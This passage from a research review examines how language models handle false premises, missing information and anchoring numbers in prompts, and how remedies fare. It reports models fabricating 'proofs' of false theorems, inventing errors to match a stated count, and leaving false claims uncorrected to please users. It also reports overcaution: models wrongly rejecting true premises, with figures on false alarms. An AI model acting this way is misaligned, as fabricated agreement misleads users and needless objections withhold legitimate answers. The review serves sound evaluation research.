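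The instruction to check problems for flaws also led seven of the eight reasoning models to write less on flawed problems, perhaps because they no longer had to find a way around the flaw. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed. With the instruction, it averaged 1,014 tokens on the flawed problems.

Without the instruction, models did best on direct contradictions and worst on mistakes in a partial solution. They also missed more of the flaws in harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 reported about 48 percent of the flaws in the easiest problems and 29 percent in the hardest.

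The main weakness of this experiment is that Li and colleagues added the instruction only to flawed problems, so a model that also started objecting to sound problems would not have scored any lower.

### Questions with something missing

Some questions lack a premise needed to answer them. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

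They also made 582 school arithmetic problems unsolvable by removing a number from each. The table compares the average length of responses to complete and incomplete problems, and shows how often the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information:

| Model | Tokens, complete | Tokens, incomplete | Identified the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
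| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The last three are reasoning models, and all of them wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 objected much less often than the ordinary models. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often detected the gap early but were slow to settle on that conclusion, and went back to guessing what the user meant. However, o1 objected slightly more often than any of the ordinary models, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at this. All of these models are now old.

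Researchers have since trained models to respond better to such questions. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to stop and ask for missing information instead of inventing it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards answers that depend on a stated condition, such as "if each box holds six". It reports better responses to incomplete questions in several model families, and competitive results on complete ones.

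Both methods rely on artificially altered problems, and neither shows that a model can get the missing information from a real user. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, the simulated user always supplies the correct premise when the model asks, but a real user may not know it. The training in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* covers only a single reply, so the model learns to ask a question but not what to do next.

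### Proving false theorems

A request to prove a false statement is a harder test, because the model may have to solve the problem before it can find the error. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from that year's mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked them, and 501 remained.

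One original problem asks for the radius of a circle that passes through all the corners of a hexagon. The hexagon's opposite sides are equal, with lengths √5, 3 and √20, and the radius is about 3.28. The altered version asks for a proof that the radius is less than 3. Working out the radius shows that no such proof exists, but a model that can't do this may write a plausible argument anyway.

GPT-5 wrote "proofs" of 28.5 percent of the false statements, compared with 33.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8 percent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 percent when it couldn't. These models are all about a year old, and AI has since become much better at mathematics, so current rates may be much lower.

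Petrov and colleagues tried more remedies on Qwen3-4B than on any other model:

| Remedy | False statements "proved" (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.9 |
| Told to be truthful and not to conform to a faulty problem | 49.4 |
| Told to look for a counterexample first | 44.6 |
| Told to identify unprovable statements | 43.7 |
| Repeated checking of its own proof | 43.1 |
| Repeated checking, with a warning about false statements | 32.1 |

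Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences between remedies mean little. But prompting clearly did at least as well as fine-tuning here. The instruction to identify unprovable statements helped DeepSeek-V3.1 even more, cutting its rate by 34.4 points, or about half. Repeated checking differs from a single instruction because the model looks for mistakes in a finished proof. Combining the two approaches worked best, though the model still "proved" almost a third of the false statements.

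The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own good responses, about 90 percent of them to altered problems and the rest to sound ones. Training with less than 80 percent altered problems had almost no effect. Accuracy on the original problems rose from 33.6 to 37.9 percent, so the fine-tuning didn't make the model worse at ordinary problems. Petrov and colleagues don't report this accuracy for the instructions, so it is unclear whether the instructions made the model doubt true theorems.

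They argue that models accept false statements to please the user, not because they believe them. When they asked Qwen to disprove the same statements, it tried 97.7 percent of the time. But a model with no view on whether a statement is true might also attempt whichever proof the user requests. The result shows that the wording of the request largely determines what Qwen attempts, which is a good reason to ask it to check whether the statement is true.

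### When the request leaves no room for an objection

Some recent models object to false premises without being told to. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes a benchmark of nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Until late 2025, every model accepted such questions at least half the time. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70 percent of the time. However, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a February 2026 audit of six commercial chatbots, found that although the best systems answered about 95 percent of questions on the day's news correctly, the chatbots did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

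How the user states the falsehood also matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question took a false claim for granted. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.7 percent with the weakest wording to 36.5 percent with the strongest. With reasoning, it fell from 80.0 to 55.2 percent. In a small test of Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found errors on 18 of 25 questions that presupposed a falsehood. The model made between one and four errors when the prompt presented the same falsehoods in other ways.

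A model may also stop correcting a false claim when the user asks it to do something with that claim. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the claims presented alone and 10.0 percent of those inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0 percent and 68.3 percent, respectively.

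The requests discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten requests per claim, and some models complied only after several attempts. The low figures may therefore be closer to a worst case than to what users normally see. But people do write prompts that specify a format and ask for nothing else, and a model that follows such a prompt strictly can't warn the user about a mistake.

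Chen and colleagues think that the model detects a false claim whether or not it goes on to correct it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the words of a false claim were about equally surprising to the model in both cases, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence, because other things, such as an unusual name, can also make a claim surprising, and they would produce a high correlation even if the model did not detect the error.

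Their remedy needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected claims and when it complied, then added this difference to that activity as the model wrote. This raised Qwen's correction rate for claims inside requests from 0 to 58.2 percent, but it reduced reasoning ability in at least one of the two models tested.

### A stated number of errors

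A number in the prompt can also be a false premise. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* asked six models to find the grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. Some prompts gave an exact number of errors, which was sometimes two too high or two too low. A model that disagrees with the number should report the errors it finds and give its own total.

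When the number rose by four, the totals reported by the GPT and Claude models rose by 3.28 to 3.74, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. The two Gemini models undercounted with every prompt, and their totals hardly changed.

A model that is told how many errors a text contains may invent errors or leave some out to match that number. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported only the misspelling "theirselves" when it wasn't given a number. When told there were six, it reported that misspelling and five things that weren't errors, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage, but only two when told there were two.

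Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the errors. In a second test, which asked for corrected text, it raised their score for the total by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

The study doesn't show whether the models were anchored or were obeying the prompt. They had to give only a list of errors and the total, so they could have given a different total but couldn't have explained why. The study recommends leaving the expected number out of the prompt, which is a form of blinding.

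### The cost of doubting true premises

Without special instructions or training, models rarely reject true premises. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the five models in the table declined at most 1.4 percent of the complete problems. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests conversations about images, found that models wrongly corrected true premises only about 1 percent of the time. Remedies for misleading premises can make models reject true ones much more often.

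Hu and colleagues saw this when they trained MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. They used questions with false premises, each paired with a corrected version, and then tested the model on other such questions and on ordinary science questions:

| Training | False premises caught (%) | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3 | 23.9 |
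| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8 | 12.6 |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6 | 1.4 |

Adding ordinary questions to the training removed most of the false alarms. But even with the larger training set, a score for how well the model's ordinary answers matched the reference answers fell from 55.0 to 49.1.

Prompting could produce far more false alarms. Without worked examples, one version of GPT-3 flagged 98.5 percent of the questions with false premises, but its accuracy was only 53.2 percent on a test split evenly between false and true premises. It must therefore have flagged about 92 percent of the questions with true premises too. With four pairs of worked examples, it still flagged about 39 percent of them.

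The problem persists in newer models. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared several methods for catching false premises, including prompts, fine-tuning and separate fact-checking of each premise. Methods that caught more false premises generally rejected more true ones. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 24 percent of the true premises in questions based on the Wikidata database and 69 percent in questions about cancer. When it also reasoned first, the figure for cancer rose to 79 percent. Wang and colleagues think the models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm.

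Such wrong objections can outnumber correct ones because most questions have no false premise. Wang and colleagues found false premises in about 13 of 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots. At that rate, 130 of 1,000 questions would have a false premise and 870 would not. If each question has one premise to check, and Gemini does as well as it did on the Wikidata questions, it would object correctly to 122 questions and wrongly to 206, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

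Wang and colleagues used the same proportions to score each method:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

A method that loses 0.1 points on true premises therefore has to gain about 0.67 points on false ones to offset the loss. By this measure, having the model just answer the question worked best, and first asking it whether the question contained a false premise worked worst.

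This calculation is only a rough guide, because a sample of 100 questions gives an imprecise estimate and false premises may be more common in questions about medicine or law. The formula also counts a needless correction as just as harmful as a missed falsehood, but someone asking how much of a dangerous drug to take might reasonably prefer a few needless corrections.

### Why checking works better than ignoring

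Instructions seem to work better on false premises than on anchors, at least for getting the model to report a real flaw. Telling models to check premises raised the rate of reported flaws by tens of points, while Lou and Sun's instruction to ignore another player's prediction left GPT-4's anchoring index almost unchanged. These results come from different tasks and measures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

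One likely reason is that an instruction to check the premise gives the model something to do. It can compare 10 percent with 20 percent, or calculate a quarter of 364, and write down the result. When told to ignore a number, the model has nothing to calculate and, like the students warned about the ID number, has no way to check whether it has succeeded.

The results in *BrokenMath* fit this explanation. Qwen accepted fewer false statements when told to look for a counterexample or to identify unprovable statements than when told to be truthful and not to conform. The differences were only 5 or 6 points in one small model, so this is only weak evidence.

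Telling a model to check the premises also makes objecting to them part of the task. DeepSeek-R1 had already found the contradiction about the yarn and only had to report it. A model given an anchor usually hasn't found a contradiction to report.

But the model has to be able to do the check well. In the library problem, both contradictory figures are in the prompt, so the model can compare them directly. For a premise about cancer treatment, it has to rely on its memory or on search results, and it may conclude that a premise is false just because it can't confirm it. A developer could ask the model to state the specific fact that contradicts a premise before rejecting it. That might stop the model from rejecting some true premises, but the developer would need to test the instruction on sound questions as well as flawed ones.

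## Whether the human findings predict what works in models

The four predictions drawn from research on people could come true in models for different reasons. A warning fails in people partly because they can't tell how much a number has shifted their estimate. If it fails in a model only because the model tends to repeat words from its prompt, a later model that repeats less might follow the same warning. A developer who wants to rely on the human findings therefore needs to know whether models are swayed for the same reasons as people.

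### Anchoring in models and in people

Bose's September 2026 study makes the most direct comparison, between gpt-oss-120b's results and a typical human anchoring index of about 0.49. The model's median index was 0 on general-knowledge questions, which is much less anchored than people, and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, which is about twice as anchored.

People tend to fall between ignoring an anchor and copying it, because they often know something about the quantity and combine that with the anchor. Bose found no such middle ground in the model, but the test included no questions that the model partly knew, so it had little chance of finding one. If copying the only number available is rational, as Bose suggests, the high index reflects missing knowledge rather than a human-like bias.

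Whether a model resists an anchor may depend on its confidence as well as its knowledge, though. Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found in 2026 that models can resist an anchor when they are confident of a wrong answer, and can follow one when they are unsure of a right answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a later study that both also worked on, concludes that anchoring depends on how strongly a model favours its current answer, and not just on whether that answer is correct.

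The later study also shows that training a model to follow instructions can change the size of the effect. It gave models 100 questions, each with nine possible answers spread between a low and a high anchor, and measured how far a slot machine's number moved the probability-weighted average answer. Adding the shifts for the two anchors gives a rough anchoring index. The index was 0.25 for the base Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for the version trained to follow instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.08 and 0.09.

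These values lie between Bose's two extremes, as human values do. But an average of 0.25 doesn't show that the model combines the anchor with partial knowledge on any one question, because a model that copies the anchor on a quarter of the questions and ignores it on the rest could have the same average.

### Copying biases from descriptions of people

Models may also behave like people because their training text describes how people behave, including in famous psychology experiments. Bose tested this by running each experiment with and without its name in the prompt.

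One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person judges the length of a line after several others have all given the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then chose the group's answer. This looks more like reproducing a known result than giving in to pressure.

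By contrast, naming the experiment barely changed anchoring. The index stayed at 0 for known facts and rose only from 0.95 to 1.01 for invented quantities. So gpt-oss-120b's anchoring doesn't seem to come from recognising the experiment, though Bose tested only this model on anchoring.

*Mimicry without understanding* (August 2026) argues that models can pick up a bias even from text that calls it a bias. Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They showed GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion research, then asked whether the models would accept various coin-toss bets. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times as much weight as gains after a review that had found strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 times after one that had found almost none. Without any abstract, the figure was 1.09.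 Qwen's figures moved in the same direction, but much less.

This is weaker evidence of mindless copying than it seems. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so following it meant basing their choices on the review. The abstracts were also in the prompt, so the claim that models absorb biases from papers in their training text is an inference.

Another of their experiments avoids the first problem. The models were told how people had responded to the same bets and then asked for their own choices. Both models moved towards the reported behaviour about as much when the report covered 43 people as when it covered 10,583, although a careful reader would give the larger sample more weight.

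If models copy behaviour they have seen described, a warning that explains a bias could make the bias worse. This would fit Bini and colleagues' finding that models gave fewer rational answers when the prompt included a summary of people's mistakes. Some similarities between models and people would then come from imitation, and a developer would have no reason to expect a remedy for the human bias to work on the imitation.

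### How words in the prompt affect the answer

Mussweiler and Strack's theory of selective accessibility holds that comparing a quantity with a number brings to mind facts that fit the number. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a simpler effect in five language models. A word that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to come next in the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the question. They call this contextual entrainment.

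Llama-3.1-8B can complete "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly, but putting the word "Asia" in front raises the probability that it answers "Asia". Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes when it appears in the prompt. These words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the prompt can multiply that by 10 to 100. A word that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is still an unlikely answer, so entrainment alone often won't change what the user sees.

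Meaning also matters, since a false statement, such as "Japan is in Africa", had a stronger effect than a true one. Related text could also help. Llama's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian it favoured "Spanish".

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and, for questions about capital cities, found 36 of Llama's 1,024. Without a distracting sentence, the wrong capital ranked about 1,757th on average among the model's possible next words. Adding the sentence raised it to 38th, and switching off the 36 heads with the sentence still present lowered it to 1,290th. The correct capital ranked first throughout, so these ranks measure how strongly the sentence influenced the model, not how many mistakes it caused.

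Entrainment resembles selective accessibility in that earlier material makes some answers easier to reach. But selective accessibility works through facts related to the comparison, which a random word doesn't supply. Entrainment also raises the probability of the word itself, whereas an anchored person usually shifts their answer toward the anchor without repeating it. Niu and colleagues disclaim any connection with human cognition.

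Both effects may occur in models. To look for selective accessibility, a researcher could ask a model whether the average temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C, then measure whether "sun" becomes more likely than when the same question uses 5°C. Niu and colleagues measured words that were in the prompt, so their results can't settle this.

Models that repeat fewer numbers from the prompt also don't necessarily give better answers. Jhang had models give probabilities on scales smaller than 0 to 100, which made it harder to repeat a percentage from the problem. The models' answers matched the problem's percentages much less often, but were further from the correct probability.

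### Where anchoring happens in Qwen and Llama

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces the effect of an anchor through the connections between a model's parts. For each question, it compares the model's scores for two of the possible answers:

m = score of the correct answer − score of the answer equal to the anchor

When the slot machine's number (the anchor) appears in the prompt, m falls, because the anchor becomes a stronger competing answer. The researchers ranked the connections by how much they contributed to this fall. They then ran the model with the anchor in the prompt, but set the top-ranked connections to the activity they had without the anchor, and measured how much of the fall this undid.

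Within each model, about two-thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The most important connections were in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama. So the two models may show similar anchoring behavior but process the number at different stages.

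The overlap between low and high anchors does not rule out selective accessibility. Under that account, a high and a low price should bring different cars to mind, but the same connections could carry different facts. Entrainment could also explain the fall in m, because the anchor was always one of the nine answers. The study locates the effect of the anchor but does not show which of these processes produces it.

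A model's behaviour can also differ from what an anchor's measured effect would suggest. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) divided anchoring prompts into four parts, one of them the anchor, and tested six small, older models with every combination of parts. The anchor's contribution was the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor was added to each of the eight combinations of the other three parts. High anchors usually raised the models' estimates, but the measured contribution didn't always change in the same direction. Half of those eight combinations leave out the question, so the mismatch may partly come from testing incomplete prompts. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to infer a human-like process when a model's estimate moves as a person's would.

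### Heads that select relevant text

Chapman and Johnson found that people looked longer at features of an apartment that matched an anchor, but they couldn't establish that this caused the change in price. In a model, researchers can change the attention and see what happens. (Attention here means how much a model draws on each part of the prompt, which is not the same as a person's gaze.)

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They identified the attention heads that attended most to that document. The top head put 29 percent of its attention on the document when the model answered correctly and 11 percent when the model answered incorrectly because of the other documents.

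They then changed the share of attention that these heads gave to the relevant document:

new share = (old share)^τ

When τ is below 1, the share goes up. With τ = 0.1, a head that had given the document 20 percent of its attention would give it 85 percent. Doing this to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59 to 92 percent, above the 85 percent that the model scored when it saw only the relevant document. Pushing the heads' attention away from the document could lower accuracy to 32 percent. The shift in attention therefore did affect the answers.

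This needs someone to mark the relevant document first, just as blinding needs someone to mark the irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues also trained a fixed adjustment to the heads that works without such marks, but it raised accuracy only to 67 percent. The adjustment did not reduce attention to the irrelevant documents. The extra attention came mainly from the start of the prompt, which often receives attention that serves no other purpose. People who receive a warning, by contrast, are asked to give the misleading material less weight.

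### Telling a model not to think of something

A warning to ignore something usually has to mention it. Psychologists have found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more likely to return, and two studies have looked for the same effect in models.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word, followed the instruction with as many as 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the word then was. In most of the models, though not in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. But a word is likely to have more influence when it has just appeared, even if nobody has forbidden it. Their other comparison used prompts without the instruction, which removed both the ban and the mention of the word. Entrainment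 could therefore explain much of the effect.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing comparison, a prompt that mentions the concept without forbidding it. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity. A forbidden concept was easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, even when the model avoided the word. At the end of the prompt, though, the signal for the forbidden concept weakened in the later layers, while the signal for a concept the model was free to use stayed strong.

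So the ban seems to have weakened the concept without removing it, whereas people show a rebound. This gives developers reason to expect that a warning will leave some influence behind, but not that every warning will backfire.

### Differences that matter for remedies

The clearest difference is that a developer can start a model afresh without the anchor, while people can't go back to not having seen it. Christian and Mazor cite studies of hindsight in which people struggled to imagine not knowing something even when they were paid to.

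Researchers can also change a model's weights and internal activity directly, but they may have to repeat the changes for each task and each version of a model. Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of fact. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, the top 5 percent of connections in base Qwen undid 92 percent of a low anchor's effect. The top 5 percent from the instruction-trained version undid only 29 percent in the base model.

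Models don't tire or lose interest either. They run the same computation on the thousandth question as on the first, so explanations of human anchoring that depend on effort, and remedies such as prizes for accuracy, have no obvious counterpart in models. The closest equivalent to fatigue is a long conversation, which can make answers worse, but a developer can start a new one.

Finally, a model may follow an instruction too literally, as GPT-4.1 did when it sided against users after being told not to be sycophantic. Christian and Mazor also found that Qwen2.5-7B slightly favoured women for a scholarship until the prompt told it not to discriminate, and then favoured men by a larger margin. Similarly, when Bose added one sentence describing gpt-oss-120b as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the model's preferences reversed in an experiment where people usually prefer a sure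 gain but gamble to avoid a loss.

People also overcorrect when they overestimate a bias. But telling a person to be sceptical probably wouldn't reverse their attitude to risk, so human experiments may understate how much a short instruction can change a model's behaviour.

### How the predictions did

| Prediction from research on people | Result in models | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bare warning does little or overcorrects | Partly upheld | Telling models to ignore race and gender moved their answers further from the blinded ones, but telling GPT-6.1 Sol to set an outcome aside removed a 46-point hindsight effect |
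| Evidence against an anchor removes part of its influence | Partly upheld | Asking for independent criteria reduced anchoring on comparison questions in two small models, but not when the number was unrelated to the question |
| Never seeing the material works best, if the filter is good | Upheld | Access to a blinded copy's answer removed significant race and gender bias, while rewriting hardly helped models that left the distractor in |
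| Training helps and lasts, but transfers unevenly | Partly upheld | Consistency training cut the trained cue's influence by 86 percent and that of eight other biases by 37 percent, but often failed when the cue moved to the end of the prompt |

Warnings seem to fail in models partly for the same reason they fail in people. Wilson and Brekke held that people can't correct for an influence without knowing its size. When Christian and Mazor gave models the blinded answer, which shows the size of the influence, the models mostly used it. The instructions that worked best asked for something other than correcting for an influence. Jhang's instruction may just have clarified that the question was about an earlier prediction, and an instruction to check a premise gives the model a specific task. So the human findings predict model behavior most reliably when a warning asks a model to undo an influence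 it can't measure.

The prediction about counter-arguments has the weakest support, because researchers have tested only related methods in models. People benefited from arguing against an anchor even when it came from their social security number, but looking for independent criteria didn't help models when the number was unrelated to the question. The experiments also don't show whether asking models for a long list of reasons backfires. Jhang found that asking for a weight with each of several estimates raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points, while using those weights to average the estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. The request itself did the harm, but giving weights is a different task from listing reasons, and nothing suggests that the models found it difficult, as Sanna and colleagues' students found listing reasons.

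The prediction that blinding will work is the safest to carry over to new models, because it doesn't depend on models resembling people. Models can differ, though, in how well they recognise the material to remove.

Models differ most from people in how they respond to training. Students who had learned about confirmation bias resisted it in a business case that nobody had connected with the lesson. Most of the models that Gupta and colleagues trained went back to following the same kind of remark when it came after the answer options, and the circuit that carries a cue to the answer was still in place. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has learned a general lesson from its training examples, even where a person would have.
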